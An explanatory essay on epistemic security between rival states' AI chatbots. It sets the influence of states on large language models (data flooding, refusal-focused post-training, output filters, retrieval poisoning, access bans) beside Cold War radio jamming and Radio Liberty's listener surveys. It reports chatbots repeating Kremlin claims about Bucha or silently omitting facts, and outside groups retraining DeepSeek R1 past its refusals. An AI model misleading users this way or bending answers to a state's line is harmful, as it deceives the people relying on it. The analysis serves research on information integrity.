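# Epistemic security when rival states each run a dominant AI information system

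## What epistemic security means and how an AI system becomes a national source of information

Epistemic security is a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and act on them when others try to distort what it knows. The idea grew out of work on pandemics, disinformation and other crises. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because people have begun to get facts from chatbots, and the companies that run them are subject to the laws of particular states. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. If people in two rival states each rely on their own state's systems, the two populations may come to disagree about the facts.

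Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in early 2022. The Kremlin maintains, against the evidence, that Ukraine staged the massacre. For *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six chatbots whether it did, along with six other questions about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. None of the four American chatbots endorsed the Russian account. Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI* that Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, repeated the Kremlin's claim to Russian speakers. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was accurate about the war in English and Ukrainian but used some of the Kremlin's vocabulary in Russian. According to StopFake, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek was vague about Bucha and added, unprompted, a line about China's support for peace.

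Two AI systems can differ without contradicting each other. A model may refuse to answer, or it may answer but leave out or play down the key facts. This softer form of censorship is harder to notice.

### Security, sovereignty and their neighbours

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Alan Turing Institute and Cambridge, popularized the term epistemic security. It calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a society can fail to meet it even when every relevant fact is public. For example, there may be more information than people can pay attention to, or technology may make it too hard to judge which sources deserve trust. The report lists both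 among the weaknesses of modern democracies.

They also divide the people who do the damage into adversaries, who mislead on purpose, and blunderers, who mislead by accident. The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), an article by one of the report's authors, gives the example of a vaccine researcher whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview sets off a campaign against vaccination. An AI developer could be either. A company that trains its model to deny the Bucha massacre is an adversary, and one whose model learns the denial from unfiltered web text is a blunderer, though the user gets the same answer from both.

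A society needs accurate beliefs to act collectively in a crisis such as a pandemic or a bank run. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that the level of accuracy it needs is rising. On that view, a society can become less safe even if its information gets no worse, because the risks it faces require more accurate beliefs than before.

Cybersecurity is narrower than epistemic security. It protects the machines and networks that store and carry information, but a chatbot that has never been hacked can still give millions of people a false account of what happened in Bucha. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) counts cybersecurity as one of seven areas of work, along with others such as local news and media literacy.

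Censorship is one way to damage the process, and there are others. Seger's imagined run on British banks needs no censor: rumours, deepfakes and a few real thefts are enough. Governments also censor in the name of protection. If Russia keeps a true report about Bucha away from Russians, it has shielded them from foreign influence, and by the 2020 definition it has made them less secure. (Seger and colleagues wrote about democracies. In applying their definition to an authoritarian state one has to allow that the adversary may be the government itself.)

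Such a government gains what Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, calls epistemic sovereignty, the authority to define and legitimise knowledge within a political community. Epistemic security depends instead on whether people's beliefs are accurate, so a state can increase its epistemic sovereignty while reducing its people's epistemic security.

Asmolov worries about how AI changes fact-checking. Experts used to check facts, and later they were joined by crowds of volunteers whose disagreements anyone could see. An AI model moves the judgment inside a system that users cannot inspect. If a state also insists on its own model, fact-checking comes under its jurisdiction. A Russian who doubts the official line on Bucha and asks a domestic chatbot to verify it may get the official line again. Asmolov expects national "bubbles" in which competing systems give incompatible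 verdicts on the same claim, and thinks democracies that build sovereign models could end up in such bubbles too. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) makes a similar forecast based on data law. It argues that if states keep their data apart, models trained on the separate data may conflict.

Both are forecasts, and Asmolov grants that the evidence so far is partial. Some of it suggests otherwise. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) put nine questions to American, Russian, Chinese, French and Ukrainian chatbots on a single day in July. All five called the conflict a war, including Russia's Alice, although Moscow calls it a "special military operation". Four said Russia started it. Alice first declined to answer, then replied "Russia" when prompted again. One run of nine questions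 is limited evidence, but it suggests that national systems still give many of the same answers.

### Five points at which a state can shape an answer

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how one works. The model receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

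Training begins with pretraining on a very large collection of text. At each position, the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 3. Training lowers the average penalty, so it pulls the model towards whatever the collection tends to contain. If most Russian pages in a collection followed "the massacre in Bucha was" with the word for "staged", training would raise the probability of that word, even if nobody at the company had an opinion about Bucha. A state can therefore influence a model, even a foreign one, by publishing a great deal of free text and removing competing versions of events from its own web. The slant may lie in a single verb. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that Russian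 state media described Crimea as "rejoining" Russia, while Ukrainian state media described Russia as annexing it. Both sets of articles came from text collected for training models.

After pretraining, developers post-train the model by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. If they show it only refusals to questions about Bucha, the model learns to refuse them. Post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, as Lin points out, so it isn't a removable layer over a neutral core, although people often picture it that way. The pretraining text wasn't neutral either.

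*R1dacted* (2025) offers some evidence that post-training has its own effect on censorship. Its researchers gathered 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and gave them to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them. Since the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censored, this result doesn't show that V3 censors less overall. It does show that two closely related models responded differently to the same prompts, most likely because of later training.

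The state seldom does this work itself. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes model developers as a new kind of intermediary that has to turn a government's broad prohibitions into working rules. A company that faces punishment only for saying too much has reason to block more than the government wants. Something like this seems to have happened in Russia. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), the head of the presidential human rights council complained in 2024 that Alice would not answer questions about Bucha, while ChatGPT would.

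A third point of influence is filters in the running service, which are separate programs that read the user's question or the model's answer and can block or replace it. Samokhodskyi told Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, that he had recorded one operating in Alice. When asked in English whether the massacre was staged, Alice gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal seconds later. DeepSeek's official app has similar filters.

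Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages or documents when a user asks a question and add them to the text the model reads. A state can influence what they retrieve by blocking sites, pressuring a search engine or filling the web with its own pages. Li and colleagues asked four models which country a disputed territory belonged to and gave them articles from the claimants' state media. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the models read. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed since. Retrieval can also fail without state interference. When Russia Matters asked who benefits from the war, the Ukrainian chatbot based its answer on a page from Quora, a site where anyone can post.

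The last point is control over who may use which model. A government can ban foreign chatbots, as Russia has moved to do, or license only domestic ones. Foreign companies can have the same effect by not offering their services in a country. Samokhodskyi notes that Western firms restrict their services in places such as Belarus, partly to comply with sanctions, which leaves the market to Yandex and DeepSeek. A Belarusian with a question about Bucha then has fewer models to ask.

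Outsiders often cannot tell which of these points produced a refusal. Lin notes that with a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private, nobody outside can distinguish the effects of the weights from those of the filters. The difference matters because, as Liu and colleagues observe, a filter applies only to the provider's own service, while a limit in the weights is present in every copy of the model.

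### Divergence, penetration and defence

Rival systems affect one another through three processes. Divergence occurs when their answers move further apart. Penetration occurs when foreign material, or foreign models themselves, enter a country's information supply. Defence is anything a state, company or user does to keep them out or reduce their effect.

The information people get from AI can diverge without anyone planning it. Chupilkin had three American models rate the same statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, on a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian). The average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but to different degrees. Users' choice of model may add to the divergence. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of people in China who use DeepSeek and ChatGPT,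 found that trust in institutions favoured the domestic model. The study suggests that such preferences could create isolated bodies of knowledge, though this goes well beyond what it measured.

Penetration can carry truth as well as falsehood. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found Russian state-linked sources in 18% of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Those citations are an example of penetration, and so is an accurate account of Bucha that reaches a reader in Moscow through an American model. Defences that keep out a forged report will also keep out a true one. Blocking also tends to increase divergence, because it removes material that the two populations would otherwise have had in common.

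### How a conversation differs from a broadcast

States have tried before to reach each other's populations and shield their own, mostly by radio. A station broadcast the same programme under its own name to everyone within range and could not tell who was listening. A chatbot answers each person individually, in their own language, and takes follow-up questions. Two neighbours who ask about Bucha in different words may get different replies, and they have no common programme to argue about. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions on a model also apply to ordinary jobs such as drafting and translating, which social media moderation never affected.

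A chatbot's provider can see each question and may keep it in logs that states can request, whereas people who tuned in to a foreign station left no trace at the transmitter. The Policy Center for the New South cites a 2017 Chinese law that gives the security authorities access to Chinese organisations' data wherever it is kept, and a 2018 American law that lets investigators compel US companies to hand over data stored abroad.

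Radio listeners also knew who was broadcasting. A chatbot's answer may blend thousands of sources, and Chupilkin warns that users can take it for an independent assessment without knowing what went into it. Suppression is harder to see for the same reason. When a station was jammed, anyone who tuned in could hear the noise transmitted on its frequency. When a chatbot refuses to answer, only the user who asked sees the refusal, as Liu and colleagues note, and even that user may not notice if the chatbot instead gives a smooth answer that omits the main fact.

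Finally, anyone can copy an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the weights, and run it on a private machine, with no signal to jam. Unlike a radio listener, who cannot alter a broadcast, the new owner can change the developer's restrictions that come with the copy. Lin describes outside groups that retrained or edited DeepSeek's R1 until it answered political questions it had refused.

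### What "dominant" can mean

One may object that no Western state runs an AI information system. Several private firms compete in the United States, and their models' positions often differ from the government's. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models "vote" on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them and Claude often abstained, yet among the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States had the voting record farthest from those of all four models, three of which are American. DeepSeek's record was closest to that of France. Votes on broadly worded principles are a poor guide to how models answer factual questions, but the result is evidence against treating American models as mouthpieces of their government.

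Competition can make models diverge even within one country. In the experiments of *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), initially identical models diverged when each learned from the feedback of a different political audience, and feedback from a shared population largely prevented this. Users also contest the firms' answers. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* describes users of the social network X who ask its chatbot, Grok, to settle an argument and then turn against it.

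The objection is right about ownership, but several owners do not guarantee several independent views. Chupilkin's three models come from three competing companies, yet their answers varied across languages in a similar pattern. When the study ranked countries by how the models answered in their languages, the rankings correlated at between 0.59 and 0.76. Models trained on much the same web can make much the same mistakes. China also has more than one developer. The larger difference between the two countries is how far a single authority can bind all of each country's developers.

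A national AI information system is the set of models, search tools and filters that most people in a state use to find facts, and that operate under that state's rules. It can be dominant because the law shuts out alternatives or because a few domestic firms have won most users. Either way, it dominates other AI systems but not yet the news as a whole. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, cited by The Strategist, only 1% of Australians named chatbots as their main source of news.

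## How Western radio reached the Soviet bloc and how jamming worked

The Communist Party controlled every Soviet newspaper and radio station, and these supplied nearly all the news that people in the USSR could get at home. Today's chatbots do not supply such a large share of people's news. The Party's main competitors were foreign shortwave stations. From 1948, it tried to drown them out by jamming.

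### The stations and what they were for

Voice of America (VOA) belonged to the US government, and Deutsche Welle was West Germany's international station. Like the BBC, both mostly covered the world and their home countries. Radio Free Europe (RFE) and Radio Liberty (RL) were surrogate broadcasters, foreign stations that report on the listeners' own country as a free domestic station would. RFE went on the air in July 1950 and broadcast to Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. RL went on the air in March 1953 and broadcast to the Soviet Union. Émigrés made the programmes in Munich, and the CIA secretly funded both stations until 1971.

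A surrogate station competed directly with domestic news. *To Monitor and be Monitored* (Johnson 2017), a history by a former director of RFE, describes how, in December 1970, RFE's monitors picked up the first hints of unrest on the Polish coast from Radio Gdansk, a local station. Within 30 minutes RFE was reporting it to all of Poland. RL did much the same with Soviet local radio, and it also read out samizdat, manuscripts that dissidents copied and passed around by hand.

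Soviet officials distinguished between the stations in their own papers. Ligachev and Chebrikov (1986), two members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, reviewed the jamming system in *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming*. They thought VOA and the BBC were slanted but granted that both tried to appear impartial. They called RFE and RL openly anti-Soviet and put Deutsche Welle and Israel's foreign service in the same group, so reporting on the listeners' own country was not the only thing they objected to.

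RL had earned some of this hostility. According to *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the Hoover Institution's summary of a 2004 conference of broadcasters and historians, RL's first programme listed the overthrow of the Soviet regime among its aims, and one early presenter deliberately sneered whenever he said Khrushchev's name. An adviser, Boris Shub, persuaded the station that this approach would repel listeners who were proud of defeating Nazi Germany, and presenters began to say "our country".

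The government stations also had limits. The Nixon administration stopped VOA from reading extracts from *The Gulag Archipelago*, Solzhenitsyn's account of the Soviet camps, because it considered the book too polemical. Eugeniusz Smolar, who once headed the BBC's Polish service, told the Hoover Institution conference that audiences in the bloc trusted the BBC most. He said they often used it to check what they had heard on RFE, which means they were comparing foreign sources with one another as well as with their own press.

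### How the signal arrived and how jammers blocked it

An ordinary medium-wave transmitter reaches several hundred kilometres. A shortwave signal can travel much further because it reflects off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that extends to about 300 kilometres above the ground. Stars and Stripes (1980) put the ideal distance between transmitter and audience at 1,500 to 3,000 kilometres. A programme sent from the Spanish coast could reach Moscow with a single reflection above Poland, so the equipment stood safely outside the bloc.

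A jammer is a second transmitter that sends noise on the same frequency as the programme. The listener's radio cannot separate the two, and if the noise arrives strongly enough, the speech becomes unintelligible. Soviet engineers delivered the noise in two ways. *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006) describes both, drawing on Lithuanian sites and the recollections of people who worked with them.

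Jamming stations in cities used groundwave jamming, in which the noise spreads along the ground. A typical station had 10 to 20 transmitters of 1 to 20 kilowatts each and an effective range of about 30 kilometres. Operators, most of them women, searched the shortwave bands for foreign programmes from a listening post several kilometres away. When an operator judged that a programme was audible, she telephoned the transmitter staff with the frequency to block. Each jammer identified itself with a two-letter call sign in Morse code twice a minute.

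Skywave jamming covered whole regions. Transmitters of 50 to 500 kilowatts, often on the far side of the target area from the foreign station, aimed noise at the ionosphere, which reflected it down to the ground 500 to 3,000 kilometres away. A country that wanted such cover therefore needed help from its neighbours. *Noise Wars* (Georgiev, 2023) cites a 1964 CIA report on agreements under which Romania, Poland, Hungary and the Soviet Union jammed for one another. When Poland ended its own jamming in 1956, transmitters in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia kept jamming RFE's Polish programmes. Engineers later traced some of the Soviet transmitters to Leningrad, Kiev and even Tashkent.

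The noise varied with the target. RFE and RL mostly got a harsh electronic roar. In 1964 jammers began using a distorted version of Mayak, a Soviet music and news programme, against RFE's Polish service. RFE staff suspected that the aim was to attract fewer foreign complaints. Jammers also used distorted Mayak against VOA and the BBC after the Soviet Union resumed jamming them in 1968. Jamming noise could also give a listener away, since a neighbour who heard it through the wall would know that the person was trying to hear a jammed station.

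### Why the countryside heard more

Ligachev and Chebrikov counted local jamming stations in 81 cities. If each city's jamming reached 30 kilometres, local jamming covered roughly 230,000 square kilometres, or about 1% of Soviet territory. Long-range jamming covered another 30% or so, less reliably. In all, 100 to 130 million of the country's roughly 280 million people lived in areas with some jamming. The two men admitted that jamming the entire country well was technically difficult and very expensive.

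Earlier Soviet inspections had found the same weakness. The KGB's *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959) summarises random checks made that April in big cities, their suburbs and smaller towns. VOA was audible in most of them. In the suburbs of Kiev, its Russian programme came through on eight frequencies between 5:30 and 6:00 in the morning. An electronics engineer who left Leningrad in 1978 told RL that reception was good from about 50 kilometres outside a city, so people with a country cottage could listen almost undisturbed in summer. Georgiev found the report of his account in the station's archive.

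Skywave jamming also had a daily gap, which engineers called twilight immunity. The ionosphere reflects a signal sent straight up only if its frequency is below about 9√N hertz, where N is the number of free electrons per cubic metre. The limit is about three times higher for a signal that arrives at a shallow angle. Sunlight frees the electrons, so both limits fall after sunset. Many of the long-range jammers stood in the east, where the sun sets first, so their signals could stop reflecting while broadcasts from farther west still got through.

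If N is 10¹² over Central Europe, where it is still light, and a quarter of that further east, where it is dark, the limits for a long path are about 27 and 13.5 megahertz. A programme sent from Spain at 15 megahertz comes back down to its listeners, while noise sent from the east at the same frequency passes through the ionosphere into space. Local jammers did not have this problem because their noise travelled along the ground. Stars and Stripes reported that, outside the range of local jammers, twilight and the next few hours were the best time for broadcasters.

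Western stations also responded with more frequencies and more power. RL told its listeners that it sometimes used 17 transmitters, with a combined power of two million watts, for a single programme. A 1982 RFE engineering report called for at least four transmitters for every jammed programme on each beam, and for replacing the old 100-kilowatt transmitters with 250- or 500-kilowatt models. Radio Beijing, which the Soviet Union also jammed, shifted its frequency slightly in mid-programme. It also broadcast some Russian programmes backwards. The jammers left these alone, but Moscow's monitors taped them, reversed the tapes and sent transcripts to the KGB.

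The broadcaster needed one more transmitter for each new frequency, while the Soviet side might need another jamming transmitter in every city it wanted to protect. A chatbot filter doesn't depend on local transmitters, so it covers a user in a village as easily as one in Moscow.

Soviet listeners picked up foreign stations on Soviet-made radios. The CPSU Central Committee's *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960) reported that up to 20 million sets could receive these stations. War invalids and amateurs who knew radio would add a shortwave band to an ordinary set for 250 rubles, and some looked for customers in Moscow's department stores. The report also blamed Soviet broadcasting schedules. Moscow's evening news reached Chita, in eastern Siberia, at one in the morning, while VOA broadcast a programme there at ten at night.

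### How large the system was and what it cost

The 1986 memorandum is the best evidence on the size of the jamming network, because officials wrote it for colleagues deciding what to do with the equipment. It lists 13 long-range centres and 81 local ones, with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts, but doesn't give the number of transmitters. Western estimates vary. George Woodard, an RFE/RL engineer, estimated about 3,000 jammers against some 150 Western transmitters. Lehtoranta's *Jamming, or deliberate interference against radio broadcasting stations* gives 2,500 to 3,000 jammers, with at least 5,000 staff. When jamming ended, another RFE/RL engineer estimated that the Soviets had 2,000 to 2,500 jammers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years*.

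Pleikys counts at least 1,600 transmitters in about 120 centres in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. This total best fits the figures for each type of station, since 81 local stations with 10 to 20 transmitters each would have had 810 to 1,620, and the long-range centres had a little over 100. The figure of 3,000 may be too high or may include reserves and equipment in other countries.

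Estimates of what jamming cost are weaker still. NZPA's *Russian jamming fails to block radio* (September 1980) cites a BBC estimate of $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. British experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* (1987) put it at $1.2 billion a year, nearly eight times as much and more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts. The broadcasters' association AIB (2020) calls the often-repeated claim that jamming cost more than broadcasting a theory. Both estimates exceed the joint budget of RFE and RL, which the Heritage Foundation's *Mobilizing the Airwaves* gives as $97.5 million for 1981. The comparison with all Western stations is less certain, and none of these figures comes from Soviet accounts.

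A veteran of Lithuania's radio frequency service told Pleikys that the jammers interfered with domestic television and radio, and that their signals even got into tape recorders and record players.

### Jamming as a measure of relations

The Soviet Union began jamming Radio Liberty within ten minutes of the station's first broadcast and did not stop for 35 years, according to the Kyiv Post's *Soviet Cold War Operations against RFE/RL Ukrainian Service*. Moscow turned its jamming of Voice of America and the BBC on and off as relations changed.

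| Date | Soviet jamming of VOA and the BBC | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February and April 1948 | Begins, first against VOA | Early Cold War |
| 1956 | Stops for about six months | Khrushchev visits Britain; the pause ends with the Hungarian crisis |
| September 1959 to March 1960 | Becomes selective, first for VOA | Khrushchev visits the United States |
| June 1963 | Stops | Talks on a nuclear test ban |
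| August 1968 | Resumes | Invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| September 1973 | Stops | Détente |
| August 1980 | Resumes | Strikes in Poland |
| January and May 1987 | Ends, first for the BBC | Gorbachev's reforms |

Sources disagree about when jamming last resumed. The Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, by RL's former head of audience research, R. Eugene Parta, dates it in one place to 1981 and the declaration of martial law in Poland, and in another to August 1980. The earlier date is right. The Cold War Radio Museum gives 20 August 1980, and the new jamming was in its third week when NZPA reported on it that September. Martial law came only in December 1981. Sources also disagree about the day in November 1988 when the jamming of RL ended, with some giving the 21st or 22nd and others the 29th.

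The selective jamming of 1960 resembled what a chatbot's filter does now. Someone had to follow the programme as it went out and block only the passages that the authorities found hostile. According to the CPSU Central Committee, jammers blocked 3% to 5% of VOA's output at first, 25% to 30% in March and April, and 75% to 95% in May. The Committee attributed the increase to VOA becoming more hostile. The censors may also have become stricter, since the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed that May.

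Some changes in jamming had causes other than diplomacy. Henry Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told President Nixon in 1969 that jamming had probably outlived its usefulness even for Moscow, but that only an order from the very top could stop it. In 1986 Ligachev and Chebrikov recommended that the Soviet Union stop jamming VOA and the BBC so that it could use the equipment to jam RL, RFE and the other "anti-Soviet" stations better. When it stopped jamming the BBC the following January, it turned those transmitters on RL and Deutsche Welle, so the noise got worse for RL's listeners even though the West could welcome the BBC decision as a thaw.

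### Hungary, 1956

RFE's most serious failure came in 1956, when Hungarians rose against their government in October and the Soviet army crushed the revolt in November. Critics in several countries then accused RFE of encouraging people to fight on by suggesting that Western help would come.

The station's written principles ruled this out, forbidding incitement to violence and any promise of imminent liberation. But Paul Henze, an early RFE official, told the Hoover Institution conference that the station was largely improvised and had no master plan. Each national service had much freedom, and managers usually checked political programmes only after broadcast. American policy was also contradictory, since Washington wanted to destabilise the bloc but told its broadcasters not to set off uprisings. RIAS, the American station in Berlin, had followed this instruction during the East German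 revolt of 1953, although its reports of strikes in Berlin helped the protests spread.

RFE's political adviser, William Griffith, reviewed some 300 Hungarian scripts in December 1956. Few broke the rules, but some that did gave the fighters tactical advice. On 4 November, as Soviet tanks attacked Budapest, RFE broadcast a review of the Western press that drew on a British newspaper to suggest that practical help might be near. A West German inquiry concluded in January 1957 that the station had not promised armed assistance, though some of its remarks could be misinterpreted. That seems a fair assessment of what the station said, but listeners under fire were likely to take a hint of help as a promise.

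RFE dismissed several Hungarian editors and supervised scripts more closely. Its later guidelines barred tactical advice, incitement and any suggestion that the West might intervene by force. The rules thus covered both the accuracy of a broadcast and what listeners could reasonably infer from it.

### How each side listened to the other

The surrogate stations needed facts from countries that their reporters could not enter, and they got much of this information from the communist media. By 1957, Johnson writes, RFE was regularly monitoring 35 stations in the Soviet bloc and transcribing up to 50,000 words a day. RL intercepted the wire that TASS, the Soviet news agency, sent to its clients in Eastern Europe. TASS often sent news to these clients before its clients at home, so RL could sometimes tell Soviet listeners about a decree or a dismissal before Radio Moscow did.

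The communist governments jammed Western broadcasts for the public, but they also transcribed them carefully and circulated digests to senior officials. The Wilson Center's *Cold War Broadcasting*, a collection of documents from the bloc's archives, includes a TASS bulletin from early 1953 on VOA's coverage of the death of Lev Mekhlis, a Soviet official. The bulletin went only to Stalin and Georgy Malenkov, who soon succeeded him as head of government. General Jaruzelski, Poland's last communist leader, read the transcripts closely, marked points he disagreed with and asked his staff for more information. Todor Zhivkov of Bulgaria complained to his Politburo in June 1989 that the monitors paid too much attention to RFE.

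Jamming left a gap inside each communist country between officials, who could read what the West was reporting, and the public, who had to strain to hear it. It did not leave the two blocs with wholly separate sets of facts. The historian István Rév has suggested that the mutual monitoring became a loop in which each side's broadcasts answered the other's. Johnson doubts this, since party instructions to the official media usually came late and RFE's editors in Munich made their own daily decisions.

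### What the Soviet bloc sent west

Radio Moscow had broadcast in foreign languages since 1929, and during the Cold War it broadcast to most of the world. The Soviet Union had a second foreign service, Radio Peace and Progress, and East Germany ran Radio Berlin International. East Germany also started two clandestine stations that pretended to broadcast from inside West Germany, one for West German communists in 1956 and one for West German soldiers in 1960. The Soviet bloc had no real equivalent of RFE. In 1957 members of Radio Moscow's German service wrote to Khrushchev proposing one that would be formally independent of any government.

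Western states mostly did not jam these stations, partly for legal reasons. The United States argued that jamming broke the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and violated the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Soviet Union replied that a sovereign state may defend itself against aggression by radio. Jamming Soviet broadcasts would have undercut the American argument. It would also have achieved little, at least in America, where few people listened to shortwave. In 1963 the Soviet leadership discussed limiting the production of shortwave sets, apparently because it mistakenly believed that the United States had stopped making them to keep Soviet broadcasts out.

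The restraint had exceptions. Britain jammed Greek broadcasts during the Cyprus crisis of the late 1950s, according to Lehtoranta. The United States had a very powerful VOA transmitter near Munich on 173 kilohertz, a frequency that Moscow also used, and the Soviet Union complained that this was jamming. Kissinger largely agreed, telling Nixon that the transmitter, which was then idle, effectively blocked Radio Moscow's broadcasts to Eastern Europe when it was on. He advised against switching it on again, which he said would be retaliating in kind. Nixon wrote in the margin that the American response had been much too soft and asked for a strong protest.

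At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet propaganda chief, Aleksandr Yakovlev, offered to stop jamming VOA if Washington helped Soviet programmes get onto AM, the medium-wave band that Americans used. Charles Wick, who ran VOA's parent body, the US Information Agency, apparently accepted. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap* (1986), he then began asking American commercial stations for airtime.

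## What surveys of hidden listeners found

Radio Liberty could not survey listeners inside the Soviet Union, because the authorities would have treated such research as close to spying. It instead questioned Soviet citizens who were abroad. At the 1958 Brussels World Fair, its researchers contacted more than 300 of them and found 65 who listened to the station. Between 1972 and 1990, its Paris-based research unit collected over 50,000 interviews with Soviet travellers.

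Parta (2007), who ran the unit from 1981, reported most of the results in *Discovering the Hidden Listener*. RL's managers used the audience figures to defend the station when politicians in Washington attacked it, so the unit had a reason to find a large audience. Outside checks on its work therefore matter more than usual.

### Conversations in shops and cafés

From 1970 the unit hired independent survey institutes to do the interviewing. *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (Parta, 2007) explains that many travellers would not agree to a formal interview, so the interviewer steered an ordinary conversation towards newspapers, television and radio, and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Interviewers did not know that any one station had a special interest in the answers.

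Parta's memoir *Under the Radar* describes how interviewers found people to talk to. In Copenhagen they waited in shops run by Polish émigrés, where Soviet tourists bought cheap electronics. In Piraeus the main interviewer owned a translation office near the port and sometimes brought out a bottle of brandy. The unit reviewed 1,514 interviews from 1981 and found that about half had taken place while people were walking, driving or sightseeing. About 15% of the people approached refused. Interviewers believed about 80% of the respondents were telling the truth, and thought most of the others were holding something back.

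In 1984 ESOMAR, the European association of market researchers, objected to the disguise because interviewers did not tell people that they were taking part in a survey and could refuse. The unit replied that it recorded no names, and that refusals had risen sharply when it tried an open questionnaire on several hundred travellers in 1977 and 1978. In 1985 an Austrian institute got around this problem by printing its questions on large cards with views of Vienna on the other side. It reasoned that Soviet visitors minded being seen answering a questionnaire more than they minded answering it. Later in the decade, as supervision of travellers loosened, interviewers could use the questionnaire openly.

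### From travellers to the whole population

The travellers were more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged than Soviet adults as a whole. About a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9% of adults. The unit corrected for this with a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which rebuilt the sample to match the make-up of the population.

Weighting corrects for a sample whose makeup differs from the population's. If party members are 25% of a sample but 9% of adults, each member's answer should count for 9/25, or 0.36, and each non-member's for 91/75, or about 1.21. The MIT program had to do this for several traits at once, so it rescaled a whole table of answers until the totals matched known figures for the population.

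Weighting can correct for having too many engineers in a sample, but not for differences between engineers who travel and those who stay at home. Such differences probably existed here, because the state screened travellers for loyalty. In *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007), the unit's former director admits that there was no real way to correct for them. Loyal citizens may have listened less than others, or denied listening, which would make the estimates too low. But people who wanted to see the West may also have been unusually curious about it, which would make the estimates too high. Nobody could tell how far the two errors cancelled out.

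The unit also compared its interviewing sites using a chi-square test, which shows whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, and left out data from sites that did not fit. This guarded against interviewers who were careless or made up answers, but it also means that the remaining sites agreed partly because the unit had removed those that didn't.

### How far the checks answer the doubts

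The unit's first check was a separate survey of people who had left the Soviet Union for good, most of them Jewish. Parta put the number of respondents at over 25,000 in 2007 and at over 15,000 in the later memoir. Emigrants had less to fear than travellers and answered a detailed questionnaire openly. They had listened to Western radio at twice the travellers' rate, as might be expected of a well-educated group that had chosen to leave, and the unit never used them to estimate the size of the audience. But the two groups chose similar stations. Among those who listened to any Western radio in 1990, 65% of travellers and 61% of emigrants heard RL, and 42% of travellers and 38% of emigrants heard VOA, according to *Data Validation* (Parta, 2007).

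Sociologists inside the Soviet Union also ran a few unofficial polls. In 1981 one group held 853 conversations in and around Moscow about the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. About 20% viewed him favourably and 30% unfavourably, compared with 19% and 35% of the travellers the unit had surveyed. But like the unit, the Moscow group disguised its questions as conversation and had no random sample, so both polls could have been wrong in the same way.

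Surveys by Soviet institutes are a better test of audience size:

| What people heard | Unit's estimate from travellers | Survey inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| Any Western station, weekly, around 1980 | 25.7%, whole country | 27%, six cities |
| Any Western station, in the past year, 1990 | 29%, whole country | 30%, three cities and a town; 33%, whole country |
| RL, in the past year, 1990 | 19.1%, whole country | 13%, three cities and a town; 14.2%, Russia |
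| Any Western station, weekly, Baltic republics | 29% (1989) | 30% (1990) |
| RFE/RL, weekly, Baltic republics | 18.6% (1989) | 14% (1990) |
| RL, Leningrad | 24% (1989) | 20% (1991) |

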